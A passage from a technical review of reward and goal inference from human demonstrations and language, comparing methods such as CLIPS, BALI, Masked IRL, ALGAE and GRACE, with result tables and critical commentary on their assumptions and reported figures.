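| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch but rarely useful later. The description "Green is +2" is useless here, where nothing is green, but it helps most in the long run. A listener who knows this can infer how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Someone who gives an instruction is probably thinking of the present patch, so the listener should not generalise much from it, whereas a description suggests that the speaker is thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues' best listener infers this horizon, H, together with the reward weights, so it does not have to assume a value for H.

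An experiment tested this with 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Participants mostly gave instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4, as the model predicts. The next table gives the average reward in unknown patches for listeners that interpreted this advice in different ways. The most a listener could earn is 1.75. Regret is the total reward a learner loses through poor choices, measured here over 25 picks during which it also learns from experience.

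| Listener | Reward in unknown patches | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Pragmatic listening helped only with instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the listener that infers H earned 0.42 more than the literal listener, which learns from an instruction only what to do when the mushroom it mentions is available. On the 1,569 descriptions, the listener that infers H earned 0.07 less than the literal one.

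The loss on descriptions comes from the model's wrong assumption that a guide cares only about the tourist's reward and so will exaggerate if that helps. In the patch above with H = 2, "Spotted is +2" is false but gives an average reward of 0.81, more than any of the three pieces of advice in the table. A listener that expects exaggeration doesn't take numbers literally, so after hearing "Spotted is +1" it still considers +2 quite likely. But the participants almost always told the truth. A listener that took descriptions literally and interpreted instructions pragmatically would have earned about 0.97.

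Participants chose their advice from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, so this experiment tests how people decide what to convey but doesn't test how a machine should interpret free text.

### A speaker with a plan

In these three studies a decision is a single choice, of a corner, a flight or a mushroom. CLIPS, the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as a language-informed IRL method, handles tasks that take many steps, and it also watches what the person does. Its model of the person has four stages:

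1. The person has a goal and makes a joint plan for both partners.
2. At each step, the person takes the next action in the plan, with some allowance for mistakes, and may decide to speak.
3. To speak, the person picks a few noteworthy actions from the plan at random and combines them into a command, for example that the assistant should hand over a blue key.
4. A large language model, prompted with examples, gives the probability of each English sentence as a wording of that command.

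CLIPS applies this model in reverse to infer the goal. It considers several levels of rationality and, in the maze puzzles, four possibilities for how much each partner minds each kind of work.

The random choice in the third stage gives the model a simple form of pragmatics. Suppose the plan for one gem has two noteworthy actions, the plan for another has three, and both include fetching the red key. Two actions can form three different requests, and three actions can form seven. A request for the red key alone therefore has a probability of 1/3 under the first goal and 1/7 under the second (ignoring the combinations that CLIPS excludes), so such a short request is evidence for the simpler plan. Unlike Lin and colleagues' customer and Sumers and colleagues' guide, however, this speaker does not choose the most helpful words.

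Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with the words-only and actions-only versions, and with a literal assistant that obeyed the instruction as efficiently as possible without considering the goal. They also asked 100 people to judge the maze puzzles. Plan length and the cost to the person are relative to CLIPS.

| Assistant, maze puzzles | Plan length | Cost to the person | Correlation with people's guesses about the goal |
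|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| Literal | 1.55 | 1.58 | – |

In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two red keys to reach the gem. CLIPS fetches both, while the literal assistant fetches one. In the simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant must infer that the person needs three of each.

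These measures of efficiency favour CLIPS somewhat, because the tests simulated the person with a program that followed a joint plan, which is how CLIPS models people. The comparison with human judges doesn't have this problem. CLIPS's judgements matched the human average more closely than a typical participant's did (0.93 against a median of 0.85), although an average is also less noisy than one person's judgements. GPT-4V, a general model that received the same rules and a picture of each puzzle, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four gems. That result dates from early 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

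### How close the four methods come to full inference

| | Explicit prior | Likelihoods | Keeps uncertainty | Averages when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* | Yes | Behaviour: no. Words: only their sentiment | Reward: yes. Meanings: no | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Behaviour: no. Words: yes | Reward: yes. Meanings: partly | Yes |
| Sumers and colleagues | Yes | Behaviour: no. Words: yes | Reward: yes. Meanings: no | Yes |
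| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Yes, over a short list of goals | Behaviour: yes. Words: yes | Goal: yes. Meanings: within a sentence | Yes |

The learner in the first study samples one set of weights from its posterior and acts on it. This makes it explore when it is unsure, but the action it chooses may not be the best on average. Lin and colleagues instead average over the posterior by using its mean.

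The first three methods need little computation, partly because they don't have to plan. The reward is a weighted sum of at most nine features, so finding the best choice under a candidate reward only requires comparing a few totals. CLIPS has to plan for every candidate goal, which is feasible because there are only four to twelve of them.

CLIPS comes closest to passing all four tests, but mostly for goals that are either reached or not. It could represent "wants the red gem" but not "would give up some speed to keep the floor dry", unless a designer added that trade-off to the list of costs. The other three methods infer graded preferences but have no term for the person's actions other than speech. None of the four combines graded rewards, demonstrations and a speaker model in a multi-step task.

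### Likelihoods from language models

*QuickLAP* (2025) combines graded rewards with both kinds of evidence. A person can physically correct a robot's movement and comment on the correction, and the robot uses both to update its belief about the reward weights. Modelling the probability of the raw sentence would be difficult, so two language models convert it into the features it concerns, a shift μ in their weights, and a confidence m. The update treats μ as a noisy measurement of the difference between the true weights and the current estimate, with more noise when m is low.

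This is close to the sentiment regression of 2020, with a language model in place of the word lists and a noise level that varies from sentence to sentence. It has the same limitation, which is that the shift and confidence don't depend on what else the person might have said. Any pragmatic inference therefore has to happen inside the language model, where nobody can inspect it. If the language model is confident in a wrong interpretation, the update will give the words more weight than a correct physical signal.

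*Language and Experience* (2025) uses the utterance itself as evidence. Its learner infers how a whole game works, including the rewards, from its own play and from other players' advice. Each hypothesis about the game is a small program. The learner prompts a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with a hypothesis to estimate the probability that someone who believed it would write the advice. The paper acknowledges that the language model does not accurately predict what people say, and relies only on the relative likelihoods of different hypotheses.

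That defence works when the language model is wrong by the same factor under every hypothesis. If it gives a sentence half the probability it should under each one, the error cancels. But if people with one belief are 10 times as likely to say something as people with another, and the language model puts the ratio at 100, the posterior will be far too confident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older base models for CLIPS because models tuned to follow instructions tend to give overconfident probabilities.

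### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their method is limited by its short list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) removes the list. Its system, BALI, helps someone cook. The person says something like "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and starts to fetch ingredients, and a language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions. A language model also scores how well each dish fits. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and either takes an action that suits the likely dishes or asks a question.

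Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. They defined a mistake as an unnecessary step by the robot. One of their comparison methods, GOOD, uses only dialogue to perform Bayesian updates over open-ended goals.

| Method | Top guess correct | True goal in top three | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD (words only) | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
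| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, smaller language model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, adding actions to words hardly improved the top guess, though it kept the true goal among the leading candidates more often. The large improvement in the top guess came from asking questions, about two per meal on average. BALI made fewer mistakes than GOOD, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from better inference, because BALI also plans ahead and GOOD does not. Ghose and colleagues report that with questions, the last wrong guess came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through the task. This is inconsistent with the accuracy they report for the top guess, which would have to be at least 93 per cent.

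BALI gives up part of the Bayesian structure to allow open-ended goals. The language model scores the dishes from the words and actions together, without combining a prior and two likelihoods. BALI does use Bayes' rule to predict how each possible answer to a question would change its belief, but it assumes that all the answers are equally likely. It therefore overrates a question whose only informative answer is unlikely.

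BALI decides whether to ask a question based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals. It asks if the entropy exceeds c × log n, where n is the number of goals and c is a penalty that rises after each question and then falls again. With two equally likely dishes, the entropy is log 2, so BALI asks whenever c is below 1, even if the dishes are fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait and the next step for both is to fetch the fruit. In the house with two beds, a question was worthwhile because the answer would change where the cup went. A rule based on expected reward would let the robot fetch the fruit first and ask only when the recipes required different steps.

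## What do large language models add to learning from demonstrations and words?

Large language models add knowledge that neither the demonstrations nor the command contains. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing can usually infer that someone carrying coffee past a laptop cares about the laptop and not the colour of the wall. LC-RL, Fu and colleagues' language-conditioned reward network, had to learn all such knowledge from its training tasks. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to select the parts of a scene that a reward should depend on, to complete vague commands, to name features that a reward lacks, and to write reward functions as code.

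### Marking what matters for a command

Hwang and colleagues published Masked IRL in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. Each state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Only the positions of the hand and the laptop matter for the command "Stay away from the laptop". But if the person stood near the laptop in every demonstration, the learned reward may wrongly depend on the person's position.

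To prevent this, the program sends the command and a description of the 19 numbers to GPT-4o, which returns a mask m with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for the rest. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, had already used language in a similar way for imitation learning, to keep the important features of a scene and hide the others from a policy.

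Masked IRL keeps all 19 numbers in the reward network's input. It discourages the network from using the irrelevant ones by adding a masking loss to its training:

L_mask(θ) = E [ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ; θ) − r(s | ℓ; θ) | ].

Here r is the reward for a state under the command ℓ, θ is the network's weights, and E is an average over the demonstrations with their commands and masks. The sums run over the states s in a demonstration and the 19 components j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the relevant components from the sum. If shifting the person's position changes the reward by 0.4, the loss increases by 0.4 under "Stay away from the laptop", but not under "Stay close to the human".

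The full training objective is L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy IRL loss and λ sets how much the mask counts relative to the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

### Why a penalty tolerates wrong masks

The masking loss leaves the laptop's position in the network's input even if GPT-4o wrongly marks it as irrelevant. The network can still use the position whenever this improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than it adds to the penalty. A simpler method would set every component marked as irrelevant to zero before it reaches the network. The same mistake would then prevent the network from learning to avoid the laptop, no matter how many demonstrations it had.

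The difference is clearer when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the components. Adding a random number to component j then changes the reward by that number times the weight wⱼ. The random number averages 1/2, so each component that the mask leaves out adds |wⱼ|/2 to the loss for every state. This is a lasso penalty. In Bayesian terms, minimising the total loss gives the most probable reward under a prior in which each unmarked weight is probably close to zero but could be large. Deleting a component corresponds to a prior in which any nonzero weight has a probability of zero, which no evidence can change.

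In the published formulas, the IRL loss is a sum over demonstrations and the masking loss is an average. Each additional demonstration therefore adds evidence, while the masking loss stays about the same size, as a prior should. The masking loss corresponds exactly to a prior only when the reward is linear, and Hwang and colleagues use a nonlinear network.

### Results with clear commands

Each simulated user's preference gave a weight of 1, −1 or 0 to each of five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. This allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. The researchers trained each network on 40 of these preferences and then fine-tuned it on 30 others. They measured the win rate, which is how often the better of two new trajectories scored higher under the learned reward.

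The LC-RL baseline is the same network as Masked IRL without the masking loss, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that loss. Unlike Fu and colleagues' original network, the baseline takes in the 19 numbers instead of images and uses a pretrained text encoder. Masked IRL matched or beat it whether the user cared about few features or many, with a win rate up to 15 per cent higher. According to the results section, the baseline needed 4.7 times more data on average to perform as well, but the abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum, so the typical saving may be smaller.

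Deletion also beat the baseline when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, whereas Masked IRL still beat the baseline. Hwang and colleagues think GPT-4o's masks left out components that mattered. This is plausible, but their figures on mask accuracy aren't a test of it, because they come from commands about a single feature. GPT-4o marked every relevant component when those commands were clear, but it may have missed some in longer commands about several features.

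For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences with 12 object arrangements per preference and two demonstrations per arrangement. Regret, the true reward lost by following the learned reward function, was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore made regret about 36 per cent higher than it was with perfect masks.

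This test used each learned reward only to pick the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A planner that can create new trajectories may find some that the learned reward scores too highly, so regret could be higher with such a planner. The researchers also found that Masked IRL's reward varied less when they added noise to irrelevant components. This is weaker evidence, because the training penalises that kind of variation.

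### "Stay away" from what?

People often leave out part of a command when they think it is obvious. A mask based on "Stay away" cannot identify the object to avoid, so Hwang and colleagues first use a second language model, GPT-5, to complete the command. GPT-5 receives the command, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same end points, which is the path the robot would take if the person had no preference about the route. If the demonstration passes farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, and no farther from the other objects, the full command is probably "Stay away from the laptop". If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 should return a command for each, and both become training examples.

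The test used six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some commands lacked the object ("Stay close") and others lacked the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the right command 76.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was missing, or about 42 per cent overall if the two kinds were equally common.

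GPT-4o then produced a mask from each clarified command. In the table, precision falls when a mask includes irrelevant components, and recall falls when it leaves out relevant ones.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

According to the paper's caption, clarification improved all three measures, but recall fell slightly. The fall is small enough to be chance, although there is good reason to expect one because GPT-5 can clarify a command incorrectly. For "Stay away", GPT-4o can mark all three objects, the right one and two irrelevant ones. If GPT-5 completes the command with the wrong object, the mask is narrower but omits the right one.

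On new preferences, clarified commands improved the win rate of every method. Masked IRL with clarified commands had a win rate 21.4 per cent higher than the baseline with ambiguous ones. That figure combines the effects of the masking loss and the clarification. It is also optimistic, because GPT-5 clarified the commands in five separate rounds and the researchers trained on the most accurate one, which they could identify only because they knew the true commands.

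Every preference in this test involved a single feature, because leaving out several objects would produce commands that nobody would say. The test therefore doesn't cover a person who says "Stay away" and cares about both the laptop and their face. The instructions to GPT-5 also include an example of the rule it should apply, which is to name the object that the demonstration stays farther from. With three objects and one active feature, a short program could probably apply the same rule, but Hwang and colleagues don't compare GPT-5 with one. Their results are good evidence for comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, but weaker evidence that this requires a language model.

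### Explaining why the demonstration was better

Hwang and colleagues took the idea of this comparison from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their method, ALGAE, builds up a list of features instead of selecting from a fixed one:

1. The reward starts with one feature, the distance to the goal, and maximum-entropy IRL fits its weight to the demonstrations.
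2. The program finds the best trajectory under this reward.
3. GPT-4o receives that trajectory and a human demonstration, along with descriptions of the task and the scene. It names one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. GPT-4o writes code to compute the feature, and IRL fits all the weights again.
5. The cycle repeats until the best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

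Suppose the best trajectory under the first reward carries the coffee straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. GPT-4o might propose horizontal distance to the laptop as a feature, and IRL would then give it a positive weight. The code computes this distance from the laptop's current position, so the reward still works if someone moves the laptop. Any remaining difference between the new best trajectory and the demonstration is evidence of another missing feature, such as keeping the cup upright. Comparing the demonstration with a fixed shortest path instead would show both differences at once.

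Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards after moving the goal. In the next table, the best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The first column averages three small mazes. The other columns are for a simulated arm with a coffee cup, and each is labeled with the feature the person cared about.

| Source of the reward | Mazes | Laptop | Height above table | Cup orientation | Person |
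|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model picks all features at once, IRL sets weights | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model picks features and weights | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| IRL on the raw state | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| None (random trajectory) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw state learned almost nothing that carried over to a new goal. The language model did much better without any demonstrations, which shows how much of an ordinary preference it can infer from a description of the task. ALGAE used both the language model and demonstrations, and did best in every column but the last. The paper states that ALGAE beat the other methods on all features, but the language model alone scored about the same when the person cared about the cup's distance from them. The two also tied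 when the researchers moved the objects instead of the goal.

Giving the language model one contrast at a time seems to matter. When prompted for every feature at once, it tended to list many irrelevant ones, which IRL could then give weight. The problem was worse in a real room, where a four-legged Spot robot had to fetch a watering can, water a plant and carry a wet rag past a textbook. Rewards the language model wrote without demonstrations included the positions of irrelevant objects, and ALGAE outperformed them by a wider margin.

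ALGAE decided when to stop by using the true features to measure how close the two trajectories were, even though it was supposed to be discovering those features. A household robot would not have access to them. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the closeness instead.

### Comparisons in the person's own words

A person can also describe the contrast directly. For example, "Move farther from the stove" compares what the robot did with what the person wanted. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) learn a reward entirely from such comments, without demonstrations.

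Before it meets a user, their program learns what comparative sentences mean from pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. One network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ, and a pretrained language model turns the sentence into an embedding ψ. The training loss is

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is small when ψ and the difference φ_B − φ_A point in the same direction. On new pairs from two simulated environments, the directions agreed 84.9 and 82.9 per cent of the time. These sentences don't express preferences, so "Move faster" applies to any pair in which B is faster, even if nobody would want the extra speed.

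The preferences come from the user, who watches a trajectory with embedding φ and types a comment with embedding ψ. The program treats φ + ψ as the embedding of an improved trajectory, which doesn't have to exist, and models the user's preference for it as

P(improved over original) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)].

A second term compares the user's comment with others they could have typed. It replaces r(φ) in the formula with r(φ + ψ′), where ψ′ is the embedding of a different comment. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove probably values that more than extra speed, or they would have asked for speed. If the distance would raise the reward by 2 and the speed would raise it by 0.5, the probability is 88 per cent in the first term and 82 per cent in the second. Training adjusts the reward network r to make both probabilities high.

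The second term is a simple speaker model that compares possible comments in pairs. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone. But the simulated users were most likely to comment on the feature that would gain the most reward, which is close to what the second term assumes, so the term might help less with real users.

Yang and colleagues then asked ten people to teach a robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments in one condition and made 20 choices between two trajectories in the other. Overall, they rated the robot's behaviour higher with comments. Each comment also took 11.3 per cent less time than a choice, even though people had to type it, partly because they watched only one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient and one found choices time-efficient, but eight found choices convenient,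 compared with six for comments.

A choice between two trajectories conveys at most one bit of information, so it is a weak baseline for language. A demonstration can convey much more, but the study did not compare comments with demonstrations or combine the two.

### Reward functions as programs

A language model can also write the whole reward function, with demonstrations as the test of whether the code is right. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, begin with expert trajectories and trajectories from a random agent. The language model writes several Python functions that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The fitness of a function r is

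f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states,

where D has the same form as Zhou and Small's discriminator, but without the shaping terms.

A program has no smooth weights to adjust, so Sapora and colleagues improve it by evolutionary search. They pick a function at random, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen, and show the language model its code and the states that the function scored badly. The language model rewrites the code, and the fittest functions survive to the next round. In some experiments, an agent then trains with the best function, and its trajectories become new negative examples.

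One version of GRACE takes a language goal as an input, so a single reward program covers many commands. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with instructions, an agent trained with this program succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent with GAIL, an adversarial method. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. A person can also read the program and check what it rewards, which is hard to do with a neural network.

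In BabyAI, GRACE uses less of the demonstrations than one would expect of an IRL method. Only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as a positive example, not the route to it, so the program learns to recognise success, as Tung and colleagues' detector did. In another experiment, the positive examples came from people using a phone's clock app and the negative examples came from other apps, so a function could separate them perfectly just by checking whether the clock app was open.

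Sapora and colleagues report that the rewards classified expert and other states with perfect accuracy in every BabyAI task, but that accuracy did not guarantee a useful reward. On OpenMatchingDoor, a level the researchers designed so that the language model could not have seen it in public code, agents succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true one. The language model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks, or GRACE's reward might equally be harder to learn from, but one level is too little evidence to tell. On a second new level, agents succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts with either reward.

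Many other systems produce rewards from text alone. Eureka (2023) writes reward code and improves it using the performance of trained agents. Sapora and colleagues point out that this requires access to the true reward. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with a description such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open" and rewards the robot as the match improves. Such rewards can speed up training, but they aren't inferred from anyone's behaviour, so two people who give the same description get the same reward, however differently they would do the task.

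### Does general knowledge work as a prior?

A useful prior makes common preferences probable without making unusual ones impossible. The ALGAE experiments support the first half of this, since the features GPT-4o proposed usually mattered and a few demonstrations were then enough to set their weights. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior matches what the person wants.

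Suppose a person carries the coffee around the left side of the table because a floorboard creaks on the right, where there is also a laptop. GPT-4o will probably propose distance to the laptop as a feature. IRL gives that feature a positive weight, and the new best trajectory also goes left. The cycle then stops because the common explanation fits the demonstration, even though it is wrong. A Bayesian learner would also rate the laptop explanation as more likely, but it would keep some probability on others and could revise its estimates after the laptop moved.

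A language model must be calibrated to keep the right amount of probability on the alternatives, meaning that answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right about 70 per cent of the time. The most relevant evidence comes from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), although its system, PLGA, trains a policy rather than a reward. PLGA looks for cases where a person responds to the same command in different ways. For example, someone throwing away a can may walk over a shirt on the floor but go around a drill. The prompt to GPT-4 describes both scenes and states that the behaviour changed. GPT-4 then lists preferences that could explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability.

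If the entropy of these probabilities is low, PLGA uses the most probable preference; otherwise it queries the person. The entropy was significantly higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for widely shared ones, such as keeping away from hot objects. In a study with 12 participants, asking people about their personal preferences led to better policies than using GPT-4's guesses.

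These results show that GPT-4's probabilities contain some information about when it is likely to be wrong, but not whether those probabilities are well calibrated. GPT-4 could give its most probable explanation 95 per cent when it should give 70 per cent, and still be less certain about favourite foods. Peng and colleagues also chose their entropy threshold of 1.0 after seeing these values. If they used natural logarithms, two equally probable preferences have an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold, so the robot would pick one of them without asking.

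In Masked IRL, GPT-5 could return one or two clarified commands for each ambiguous one. It returned 1.12 on average, so it gave two in about 12 per cent of cases. None of its commands was right in 23.6 per cent of cases, so even if every pair was wrong, it gave a single wrong command in over 11 per cent of all cases. The number of commands was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 had made a mistake. Later models may make fewer mistakes, but a robot would still need a way to tell when one was likely.

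### What a mask and a single reward leave out

A binary mask cannot record such doubts. If GPT-5 assigns a 60 per cent probability to "Stay away" referring to the laptop and 40 per cent to it referring to the person, the mask must either leave out the person or mark both as equally relevant. It would help to change the masking loss slightly so that mⱼ could be a probability. The factor 1 − mⱼ would then be 0.4 for the laptop's position and 0.6 for the person's, so the network would need slightly more evidence to use the person's position.

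But separate probabilities for each component cannot express that the command refers to one object or the other and not both. For that, the learner would need a probability for each whole mask m:

p(R | D, u) ∝ p(D | R) × Σₘ p(R | m) × p(m | u).

The sum turns the language model's readings of the utterance u into a prior over rewards, which the demonstrations D then update. If the demonstration is twice as probable under the "person" reading as under the "laptop" reading, the weights become 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "person" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "laptop". The "person" reading then has a probability of 57 per cent, but the robot still has good reason to keep clear of both or ask. The probabilities p(m | u) have to come from the command alone, so GPT-5's clarifications would be unsuitable because they already use the demonstration.

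Even a correct mask leaves much of the reward undecided. "Stay away from the laptop" indicates that the positions of the hand and the laptop matter, but not how far away the hand should stay or how long a detour is worthwhile. A few demonstrations narrow the range of plausible rewards but still leave more than one, and Masked IRL, ALGAE and Yang and colleagues' method each keep a single fitted reward from that range. GRACE ends its search with a population of programs but returns only the fittest, so the robot cannot use disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

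Hwang and colleagues name explicit uncertainty estimation in the masking process as future work. Researchers can get several masks or programs for the same command just by calling the language model more times, and the frequency of each one could serve as an estimate of the probability that it is right. To test those estimates, they would need a large set of commands from people whose preferences they know, including people with unusual preferences.
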